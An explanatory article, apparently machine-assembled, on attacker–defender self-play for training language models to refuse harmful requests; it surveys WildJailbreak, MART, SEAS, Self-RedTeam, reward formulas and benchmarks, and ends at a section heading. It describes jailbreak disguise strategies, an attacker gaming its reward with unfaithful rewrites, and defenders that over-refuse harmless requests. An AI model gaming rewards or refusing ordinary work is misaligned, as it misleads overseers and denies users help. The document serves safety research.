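# Attacker–defender self-play for training language models to refuse harmful requests

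## What is attacker–defender self-play, and which problem is it meant to solve?

Attacker–defender self-play is a method of training language models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker learns to write prompts that draw harmful answers out of a defender, and the defender learns to answer those prompts safely while still helping with harmless ones. The two can be separate language models or one model given different instructions for each role. They are trained against each other, so the attacks keep changing as the defender improves. The method is meant to address the weaknesses of the fixed lists of harmful prompts used in ordinary safety training.

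### Training on a fixed list

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far, and writes by drawing from those probabilities. In machine learning, such a model is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation. Developers shape the policy after its initial training in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the model's weights to make good answers to example prompts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A good answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal or a reply that offers safe, related information.

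Both techniques need prompts, which usually come from a collection compiled beforehand. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, introduced a large public collection called WildJailbreak. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The dataset contains 262,000 prompts with answers, of four types: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, harmful requests written as jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

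The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, on general instructions plus different parts of this dataset. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The last column shows the share of harmless jailbreak-like prompts that the model refused. Lower is better for both measures.

| Safety data in training | ASR, plain harmful prompts | ASR, disguised harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless lookalikes |
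|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised prompts and lookalikes only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful prompts only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain prompts alone produced a model that refused nearly every openly harmful request but complied with more than half of the disguised ones. Training on all four types together greatly reduced compliance with disguised requests, but the same procedure generated both the disguised test prompts and the training prompts. On a separate collection of human-written jailbreak templates, the model trained on all four types had an ASR of 14.0%, far below the 66.0% of the model without safety data but about eight times its own rate on the disguised test prompts.

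The more recent *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models across many safety tests, similarly reports a 47-point gap between a model's results on different kinds of jailbreak. It concludes that resistance to one style gives "almost no guarantee" of resistance to another. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) describes how an attack can keep its harmful aim and change only its wording. Models probably fail to refuse some reworded attacks because their training examples tie refusal to particular wordings. The same dependence on wording can also make models refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) found that a Llama 2 chat model refused to say where to buy a can of coke, and attributed such refusals to excessive sensitivity to certain words.

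Making a fixed list of attacks more varied can help the defender resist new ones. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model trained on several kinds of jailbreak resisted two kinds absent from its training data better than a model whose jailbreak prompts came only from WildJailbreak. The better argument for self-play is that once the defender refuses every harmful prompt on the list, all those refusals earn the same reward and the updates have nothing left to correct, although jailbreaks outside the list may still work. An attacker that trains alongside the defender is rewarded for finding those jailbreaks. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, conjecture that current models are weak because of the usual training methods, and propose joint training instead.

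### One exchange, step by step

An exchange begins with a seed prompt, a plain request that the attacker will rewrite. The seed is either harmful or harmless, and the attacker is told which. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each: a request for a program that deletes government files, and a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker should turn the first into a less obviously harmful prompt with the same aim, and the second into a prompt that looks suspicious but is still innocent.

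The defender then receives the rewritten prompt, without the seed or the class, and answers it. A judge, which is a model or classifier, then labels the exchange. In the system of Liu and colleagues, it labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced this judge, illustrates the need for the refusal label with the question of how to kill a Python process, which means to stop a running program. An answer and a refusal are both harmless text, so a judge that checks only for harm cannot tell whether the model helped or refused.

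The labels determine two rewards. One part of the defender's reward depends on whether its answer was harmless, the other on whether it refused when it should have and helped when it should have. The attacker gets the same amounts with the sign reversed. If each part counts for one point (a value chosen here for illustration), the possible results are these:

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
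|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless reply, no refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless help | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The game includes harmless seeds, shown in the lower rows, because with only harmful seeds the defender could collect the full reward every time by refusing everything. The attacker also needs a constraint, since it could turn the request to read public files into a request to steal secret ones, leaving the defender to answer a different request. Liu and colleagues therefore add a bonus when the rewritten prompt keeps the class of its seed and a penalty when it does not. Paulus and colleagues are stricter and never let a rewrite win a comparison if it changes the seed's meaning.

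Finally, training updates both policies. Suppose the defender refused the disguised request to delete files. The defender's update makes that refusal more probable for prompts of this sort, and the attacker's update makes the unsuccessful disguise less probable, which leaves more room for other disguises. Had the defender written the program, both updates would have gone the other way. In symbols, the attacker ρ turns a seed *s* into a prompt *x*, the defender π answers with *y*, and each side maximises its own average reward:

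$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{att}}(s,x,y)\right], \qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{def}}(s,x,y)\right]$$

Each average depends on what the other side currently does, unlike in training on a fixed list. Both groups also subtract a penalty when a policy drifts far from its starting model. For Paulus and colleagues, this penalty keeps the attacker's language readable, and they say their method therefore concerns attacks in natural language. For attacks that append strings of gibberish found by numerical search, they point to filters that detect improbable text.

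### Choices that separate the methods

Methods differ in timing. In round-based training, the attacker produces a batch of prompts, the defender trains on it, and the cycle repeats. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that MART, a method from 2023, generated new attacks four times during training. In online training, every update uses prompts and answers that the current policies have just written. Rounds are easier to organise, but during each round the defender trains against a fixed attacker.

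A designer also has to decide how many models to train. Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, uses one set of weights for both roles. Paulus and colleagues use a separate model for each role because they doubt that a model that can write good attacks can also be a safe defender.

The game is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, $R_{\text{att}} = -R_{\text{def}}$, as in the table of points above. Paulus and colleagues object that a zero-sum game can make the attacker's task too easy. Under their judge, nonsense from the defender is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer, so the attacker could succeed just by causing nonsense. They instead reward the attacker for two definite errors by the defender, helping with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one.

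Most of these systems pit one attacker against one defender. Another option is to use a population of opponents, such as earlier versions of the same policy, to reduce the risk that the defender adapts only to one opponent's habits. Liu and colleagues cite one such method for defending against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a message or document are meant to override those a model should follow.

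### How to tell whether it worked

The usual measure is ASR. If an attack method produces *N* prompts and the judge finds a harmful answer to *k* of them, the ASR is *k*/*N*. On its own the number can mislead badly. Take four imaginary models and give each 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests:

| Model | Harmful answers | ASR | Harmless requests answered | Benign compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
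| Refuses everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Answers everything | 200 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Very cautious | 4 | 2% | 130 | 65% |
| Balanced | 12 | 6% | 190 | 95% |

A model that refuses everything ranks first by attack success rate (ASR), but nobody could use it. Benign compliance, the share of harmless test requests that a model answers, reveals this over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines as declining to help although a safe and plausible answer is possible. A real defence can come close to refusing everything. When Liu and colleagues applied LLM-LAT, a rival defence, to a Llama 3.1 model, harmful answers almost disappeared, but benign compliance on one test fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. Milder versions of this trade-off are common. Across 32 models, *OR-Bench* found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how often a model refused toxic prompts and how often it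 refused safe ones.

The judge is a further source of error. Many early studies counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that such answers are often vague or incoherent, and proposed this score instead:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

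Here *refused* is 1 or 0, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. An evasive answer rated 0.25 on both terms gets a score of 0.25, whereas a simple refusal counter would record a complete success. Compared with human ratings on the same scale, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while the new score overstated it by 0.01. Using a stronger model as judge does not guarantee accurate scoring. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluation procedures on the same judge model and found that their agreement with human labels varied widely. Human annotators also disagree with each other. In the test set of Rao and colleagues, which had three annotators per item, kappa (agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) was 0.72 on whether an answer was a refusal and only 0.50 on whether it was harmful.

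This matters especially in self-play because the judge supplies the reward and, in many studies, also scores the final test. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a method tested on the same metric it optimised may score well only by exploiting flaws in that metric, and they recommend testing with a separate classifier.

Six benchmarks recur in this literature:

- HarmBench measures how often attacks bring a model to carry out 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images.
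- WildJailbreak's test portion measures refusal of 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and compliance with 250 harmless lookalikes.
- WildGuardTest measures how well a judge's labels match human ones on 1,725 prompt–answer pairs, and researchers also use its prompts to test defenders.
- StrongREJECT measures how much usable information a model gives in reply to 313 forbidden prompts.
- OR-Bench measures over-refusal on 80,000 safe prompts that models are prone to refuse, with about 1,000 especially hard ones and 600 toxic prompts as a check.
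- XSTest measures over-refusal on 250 hand-written safe prompts with alarming vocabulary, next to 200 unsafe counterparts.

Liu and colleagues use only the toxic prompts from OR-Bench, so their OR-Bench results measure refusal of harmful requests, not over-refusal. They measure over-refusal with XSTest and WildJailbreak, but Cui and colleagues had already found XSTest too easy for newer models.

Benchmarks are fixed lists too. For the adversarial part of HarmBench, Liu and colleagues used 1,500 ready-made attacks that other researchers had generated against older models. An adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the answers of the model under test, is a harder test. Before any self-play, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in their study had an ASR of 27.8% on the ready-made attacks and 88% against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans over several turns of conversation. Part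 of the gap arises because the two tests use different judges and X-Teaming gets ten plans for each harmful behaviour. Even so, a low ASR on ready-made attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist adaptive ones.

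## How did the first methods train attacker and defender in rounds?

The first systems to train an attacker and a defender against each other appeared in 2023 and worked in rounds. Online methods, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, came later. Both grew out of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults before release. Human testers had previously done most of this work.

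### An attacker with a fixed target

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model in place of human testers. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier estimated the probability that each chatbot reply was offensive.

Without any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more likely the classifier thought it was that the reply was offensive. They added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, to stop the attacker from repeating a single successful question. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% contained the word "invisible".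 With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

The chatbot's weights stayed the same throughout, so a question that worked once kept working and the attacker had little need to find others. Perez and colleagues suggested that later research could train the attacker and chatbot jointly, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces imitations of real data and a second learns to detect them. They thought joint training might make the chatbot much more robust "by repeatedly finding and fixing failures", but did not try it.

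### MART: fine-tuning on what worked

*MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming; Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker and a defender in rounds. Both start from the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, fine-tuned on fewer than 4,000 ordinary instructions with answers. The researchers also wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts without answers, each labelled with a harmful topic and a style of attack. They used about 1,700 for training and kept the rest for testing.

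Before the first round, the attacker learns to imitate. The researchers draw two training prompts with the same topic and style, and fine-tune the attacker to produce one when given the other. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The attacker receives prompts that succeeded in the previous round (at the start, the handwritten ones) and writes similar new prompts.
2. The defender answers them.
3. Two reward models, which Meta had built for its Llama 2 chat models, score each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
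4. If the safety score of an answer is low enough, its prompt counts as a success. The researchers pair that prompt with the older one it came from, and fine-tune the attacker to produce the new prompt from the old.
5. If an answer scores above a threshold on both scales, it becomes a training example for the defender.

The helpfulness threshold keeps bare refusals out of the training data. One refusal scored 0.91 for safety but was excluded because it scored only 0.27 for helpfulness. Another response, to a question about evading tax, said that evasion is illegal and then described lawful ways to pay less. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it was included. Thresholds of 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness worked best, though results changed little across the range tested.

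The next round starts with the updated weights of both models and the list of successful prompts. The defender's accepted answers are used for only one update. The defender learns nothing from a prompt if it gives no acceptable answer, although such prompts expose its worst weaknesses. Few answers passed in the first round, so Ge and colleagues generated extra ones with a safety warning placed before the prompt. They dropped the warning afterwards because it made a better-trained defender too cautious. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt to find more that passed.

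The table shows the violation rate, their name for the attack success rate (ASR), as the safety reward model measured it.

| Test prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, held out from training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Collected by Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Written by MART's attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

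The reduction of "up to 84.7%" in the paper's abstract is relative and refers to the first row, where the rate fell by 26.6 percentage points. The reward model that produced these figures also selected the defender's training answers. Human annotators found a smaller improvement on the same prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Their rates for other models were 5.6% for GPT-4 and 4.2% for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had red-teamed with hundreds of people. Halving the rate with so little human writing is still a considerable result.

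Helpfulness fell only slightly. The reward model's scores on 480 everyday questions were 3–4% lower after the fourth round than after the first, and its scores on AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 instructions, barely changed. However, neither set measures over-refusal.

MART also provides some early evidence that the attacker needs to keep learning. When Ge and colleagues replaced the attacker with a model that only saw examples of attacks and never updated its weights, the replacement produced the fewest successful attacks and the smallest gain in safety. They also tried GCG, a numerical search for strings of text that make a model comply. GCG drew the most harmful answers in the first round but became much less effective once the defender had trained on its output, probably because the odd strings are easy to recognise.

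Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only about one attack in ten succeeded, which gave them too little training data for another round. They suggested using human testers or other attack methods to go further.

### SEAS: learning from pairs

Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) also trained in rounds, but in their method, SEAS (Self-Evolving Adversarial Safety), the defender learned from its failures. SEAS has three stages, and the researchers repeated the last two for three rounds.

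The initialisation stage fine-tunes two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The attacker trains on 16,000 adversarial prompts. The defender trains on about 101,000 ordinary instructions, with no safety training, so that any later improvement comes from the method.

In the attack stage, the attacker receives 5,000 inputs, each containing three example prompts of the same type. It writes five new prompts per input, and the defender writes five answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the resulting 125,000 exchanges.

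In the adversarial optimisation stage, both models train on pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO). For the attacker, a pair consists of a prompt that drew a harmful answer and one that did not. For the defender, it consists of a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. If *x* is the input, $y^+$ the preferred output, $y^-$ the rejected one and $\pi_i$ the model from the previous round, then the new model π minimises

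$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how close the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls when the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. MART's fine-tuning, by contrast, only makes good answers more probable.

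After one round, DPO had reduced the ASR on the researchers' own test set from 62.2% to 21.4%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same data left it at 67.9%. Diao and colleagues also present a comparison with MART, but the MART figures are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning in their own system. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the two training losses than about MART as Ge and colleagues ran it.

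Diao and colleagues conclude that three rounds brought the defender to a safety level comparable to GPT-4. Their measurements, made with the GPT-4 Turbo of the time, support this only in part:

| Model | ASR, SEAS test set | ASR, BeaverTails | ASR, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender before the first round | 62.2% | 24.9% | 20.4% |
| Defender after three rounds | 7.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
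| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.5% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The defender beat GPT-4 only on the test set drawn from the same collection as the attacker's training prompts. On the two public sets, GPT-4's ASR was at most a third of the defender's. Meta's own safety-trained version of the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the defender on all three test sets, but it refused many harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

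The defender kept its general ability. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 4.6 to 13.3. The gain came from general data that the researchers mixed into each round to prevent a decline, since a model trained on that data alone scored 13.4.

The attacker improved as well, and evidently not only against the small defender it trained with. Diao and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, a model that took no part in the training, and report a "50.66% increase" in ASR, meaning a rise in percentage points from 6.02% to 56.68%. Against GPT-4, its ASR rose from 16% to 66%.

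Diao and colleagues also tested whether training in rounds mattered. They pooled the data from all three rounds and trained the original defender on all of it at once. The attack success rate against this model on their test set was 26.8%, compared with 7.0% for the model trained in stages on the same data.

### Populations and classifiers

In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) keep every version of the attacker and defender, whereas MART and SEAS keep only the latest. They treat red-teaming as a zero-sum game between a population of attackers and a population of defenders, played in three-turn conversations. In each iteration, a new attacker trains against a mixture of the earlier defenders, and a new defender trains against a mixture of the earlier attackers. They set the proportions of each mixture by solving the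 game between the existing populations. The attacker also earns a bonus for variety, because an attacker trained against a fixed defender had asked about stealing in 54.7% of its prompts.

To measure progress, Ma and colleagues calculated how much the two sides together could gain if each switched to its best strategy while the other kept its current one. This quantity, called exploitability, is zero at a Nash equilibrium. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations with 3-billion-parameter models. The ASR in the opening turn fell from 52% to 1%, but the opening prompts came from the training set. In the later turns, which the attacker wrote itself, the ASR ended at about 10%.

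The defender can also be a classifier instead of a chatbot. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DuoGuard, a classifier with half a billion parameters that labels text as safe or unsafe in four languages. In each round, an attacker rewrites labelled examples. The researchers add the rewrites that the classifier mislabels to its training set and retrain the classifier from scratch on the whole set, so earlier attacks stay in the training data, unlike in MART.

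DuoGuard averaged an F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, of 74.9 on six English benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, a classifier 16 times its size, averaged 63.4, though it did better on two of the six. It is hard to say how much of DuoGuard's lead comes from training against an attacker. Deng and colleagues started with about two million labelled examples, 81% of them in English. The attacker's first batch was 87% French, German and Spanish, and DuoGuard improved most in those languages. Extra text in those languages might have achieved much of this improvement without an attacker.

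Researchers kept using rounds after 2024. In *MTSA*, for example, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) applied them to attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

### Opponents that are out of date

The results of Diao and colleagues show how quickly an opponent goes out of date. They tested every version of their attacker against every version of their defender. The table gives the ASR for each pairing:

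| | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Defender after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker after round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker after round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker after round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

In the first round, both models trained on exchanges between the original attacker and the original defender, so each learned to counter an opponent that was then replaced. The new defender cut the original attacker's attack success rate from 54.9% to 16.4%, but the new attacker succeeded against it 59.0% of the time. Against the original defender, the new attacker's success rate was 88.2%.

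By the end, the attack success rate (ASR) against the defender was 7.0% on the fixed test set, but the latest attacker's ASR had risen from 54.9% to 74.0%. The outcome depends on the models, however. When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the latest attacker's ASR against the latest defender fell from 32.9% to 1.1%.

Training against a population of attackers, as Ma and colleagues did, protects a defender against forgetting old attacks, but the defender still trains only against past versions of the attacker. Shorter rounds make those versions more recent, and online training leaves them only one update behind. Writing new prompts takes extra time, though. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone on fixed attacks.

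## How can one model play both attacker and defender?

A language model's output depends on the text placed before it, so the same weights can produce an attack under one instruction and a refusal under another. In shared-weight self-play, one model writes a prompt as the attacker, answers it as the defender, and learns from both roles in the same update. Liu and colleagues released such a system, Self-RedTeam, in June 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Safety Self-Play, a second system released in January 2026, adds a memory of past failures.

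### Two roles, two instructions

Self-RedTeam draws 26,000 seed prompts from the training portion of WildJailbreak, half of them plain harmful requests and half plain harmless ones. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds and the defender receives the rest unchanged, so the defender practises on both disguised and ordinary requests.

In symbols, θ stands for the shared weights, $I_A$ for the attacker's instruction and $I_D$ for the defender's. The model turns a seed *s* into a prompt *x*, and then answers *x* with *y*:

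$$x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, I_A), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, I_D)$$

The attacker's instruction has one version for harmful seeds and another for harmless ones. To win under either version, the attacker must rewrite the seed so that the new prompt stays on the same topic, a safety classifier still puts it in the seed's class, and the defender fails. The defender's instruction is only to reason first and then answer. It doesn't mention the game or safety, just as a deployed assistant gets no warning that a prompt is an attack.

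In both roles, the model writes its reasoning in one marked section and its public output in another. The training program passes on only the public output, so the judge receives neither side's reasoning and the defender never receives the attacker's plan. That plan would reveal the purpose of a disguised prompt. This method, which Liu and colleagues call hidden chain-of-thought, also affects how often some models refuse harmless requests.

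Liu and colleagues first experimented with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse. They chose it because it still followed instructions well but had no safety constraints. For the conference version of the paper, they trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families, including some with their usual safety training.

### What each role earns

The judge, WildGuard, supplies three yes-or-no labels for each exchange. Let $h_x$ be 1 if the prompt is harmful, $h_y$ be 1 if the answer is harmful, and $f_y$ be 1 if the answer is a refusal; otherwise each is 0. Two rewards follow from these labels:

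$$R_{\text{harm}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if } h_y = 0 \\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{if } h_y = 1 \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{refusal}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } f_y = h_x \\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } f_y \neq h_x \end{cases}$$

These are the defender's two outcome rewards from the exchange described earlier. The designer chooses their sizes, $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$, and the attacker again receives both rewards with the sign reversed.

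Two further terms complete the totals. $R_{\text{format}}$ is positive if a program can separate a role's reasoning from its public output and negative if it cannot. The starting models do not use this format by default, so they have to learn it during training. $R_{\text{revision}}$ is the attacker's bonus for keeping the seed's class, or its penalty for changing it. The totals are:

$$R_D = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{\text{format},D}$$

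$$R_A = -R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{\text{format},A} + R_{\text{revision}}$$

Only the first two terms cancel between the players, so the full game is not zero-sum. The safety theorem in the same paper, however, concerns a zero-sum game.

The table shows which behaviours the outcome rewards favour by comparing the defender's reward for four simple policies when half the prompts are harmful. It leaves out the format term and, again as an illustration, sets $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ to 1.

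| Defender's policy | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful prompts, answer harmless ones | +2 | +2 | 2 |
| Refuse everything | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Comply with everything | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reply to everything with vague, harmless text | 0 | +2 | 1 |

Telling the two classes apart earns twice as much as refusing everything, and the whole advantage comes from the harmless prompts.

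The reward still leans towards caution. Suppose the defender cannot tell whether a prompt is harmful, and the probability that it is harmful is *p*. Refusing earns 2*p* on average, and complying earns 2 − 4*p*, so refusal pays better once *p* exceeds one third. For other reward sizes, the threshold is

$$p = \frac{r_{\text{refusal}}}{r_{\text{harm}} + 2\,r_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A larger $r_{\text{harm}}$ lowers the threshold and makes the defender refuse more doubtful prompts. A larger $r_{\text{refusal}}$ raises it, but never above one half.

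In the last row of the table, a vague reply to a harmless question gets the same reward as an excellent one, because WildGuard labels whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, but not how good it is.

The attacker's reward includes a revision term because the attacker could otherwise gain by turning harmless seeds into harmful requests. With a harmless prompt, it earns −2 if the defender helps and 0 if the defender refuses, whereas a successful harmful prompt earns +2. With the revision reward also set to 1, a faithful rewrite of a harmless seed earns −1 in total if the defender answers it. A rewrite that makes the seed harmful earns +1 if the attack succeeds and −3 if the defender refuses. If such attacks succeed more than half the time, changing the class still earns more on average than a faithful rewrite that the defender answers.

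A weak defender that never learns makes it easy for the attacker to gain from rewrites that change the seed's class. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's class fell to about 50%. An attacker that made every prompt harmful would produce the same figure, because half the seeds are already harmful. They suspect that the attacker was exploiting unfaithful rewrites to raise its success rate. If the defender learns to refuse most attacks, the attacker loses points for these rewrites.

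### One training step

The training algorithm is REINFORCE++, a form of reinforcement learning that needs no second network to predict rewards. Each step runs as follows:

1. The program freezes a copy of the current model, which generates a batch of exchanges in both roles.
2. WildGuard labels the exchanges, and the program calculates each role's total reward.
3. The program converts these rewards into an advantage for every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at one time. A positive advantage means that the update should make the token more probable.
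4. It normalises the advantages separately for attacker and defender.
5. It updates the shared weights on both roles' tokens, then begins again with new exchanges from the updated model.

For role *P* and the token at position *t* in an output of *T* tokens, the advantage before normalisation is

$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \text{KL}(i)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the model before training. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, and Liu and colleagues used 0.01. At that value, the summed divergence would have to reach 100 to cancel a reward of 1, so the penalty leaves the model a lot of room to change.

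Normalisation then subtracts the average advantage of the same role and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread:

$$A^{\text{norm}}_{P,t} = \frac{A_{P,t} - \text{mean}(A_P)}{\text{std}(A_P) + \epsilon_{\text{std}}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\text{std}}$ prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues report that treating the roles separately was particularly important for good performance. To see why, suppose the defender refuses three attacks and answers the fourth harmlessly. Its outcome rewards are +2, +2, +2 and 0, and the attacker's are −2, −2, −2 and 0. The table shows the advantages after subtracting the average, ignoring the other terms and the division.

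| | Three refused attacks | Fourth attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, separate averages | −0.5 each | +1.5 |
| Attacker, one shared average | −2 each | 0 |
| Defender, separate averages | +0.5 each | −1.5 |
| Defender, one shared average | +2 each | 0 |

The fourth attack came closest to working. With separate averages, the update makes that attack more probable and the defender's weak response to it less probable. With one shared average, both get an advantage of zero, so the most informative exchange for either role contributes nothing. The attacker would learn only what to avoid, with no indication of what to write instead. Dividing by the spread of each role's own rewards also stops the role with the more variable rewards from dominating updates to the shared weights.

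The last step limits how far one batch can move the model. Let $q_{P,t}$ be a token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the frozen copy wrote it. The program minimises

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(q_{P,t}\,A^{\text{norm}}_{P,t},\ \text{clip}(q_{P,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A^{\text{norm}}_{P,t}\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good token's probability has risen by the permitted amount, raising it further brings no benefit, and the same applies to lowering a bad token's probability.

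### Why the training also includes ordinary conversation

The game teaches the defender when to refuse but does little to reward good answers, as the vague replies in the earlier table show. Liu and colleagues saw the effect on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to everyday instructions with those of a reference model. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model won 33.4% of comparisons before self-play and 20.7% after. The modified Llama model's answers became about three-quarters shorter.

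They therefore added supervised fine-tuning to the same training loop, using 30,000 prompts. Half were plain harmless requests from WildJailbreak, and half came from HelpSteer3, a public collection of general requests. The starting model answered each prompt and then wrote a line of reasoning that could have led to its answer. Training a model on its own earlier output is called self-distillation. It requires no human-written answers and draws the model back towards the way it wrote before the game. With these data, the Qwen model's win rate returned to 34.9%, but its defence against disguised attacks became somewhat weaker.

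Liu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to the reward, which does not directly encourage natural dialogue, but their comparisons suggest that the reasoning format is another cause. When the Qwen model played the same game without hidden reasoning, its win rate was 31.7%, close to its starting rate. When it used hidden reasoning but trained only as a defender on fixed attacks, the rate was 22.9%. Most of this model's loss therefore seems to come from learning to reason before answering under a reward that does not measure quality. The supervised examples contain both reasoning and full answers, which probably explains why they restore quality so well. The modified Llama model's win rate fell from 19.2% to 13.7% even without hidden reasoning, so the reward itself probably lowers quality too.

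### What it costs

Using one model saves memory, because the hardware does not have to hold a second set of trainable weights. Liu and colleagues report that self-play needed no more GPU memory than training the defender alone on fixed attacks. It did take longer:

| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Defender alone, fixed attacks | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
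| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Defender alone, with supervised data | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play, with supervised data | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

Without supervised data, the 44–48% of extra time is in line with the amount of extra text. The attacker rewrites half the seeds, so it writes one new prompt for every two defender answers, which makes 50% more training samples.

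When both methods included supervised data, self-play took almost the same time on Llama as defender-only training on fixed attacks, which Liu and colleagues present as a sign of efficiency. On Qwen, self-play was still about 15% slower. Efficiency doesn't easily explain the Llama result, because adding the same supervised data lengthened self-play by 50 minutes but defender-only training by 105. Some difference between the runs may account for the similar times, so the Qwen figure is safer to rely on. The extra time is still modest, and the defender-only times leave out the work of producing the attacks.

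### Safety Self-Play: a graded score and a memory of failures

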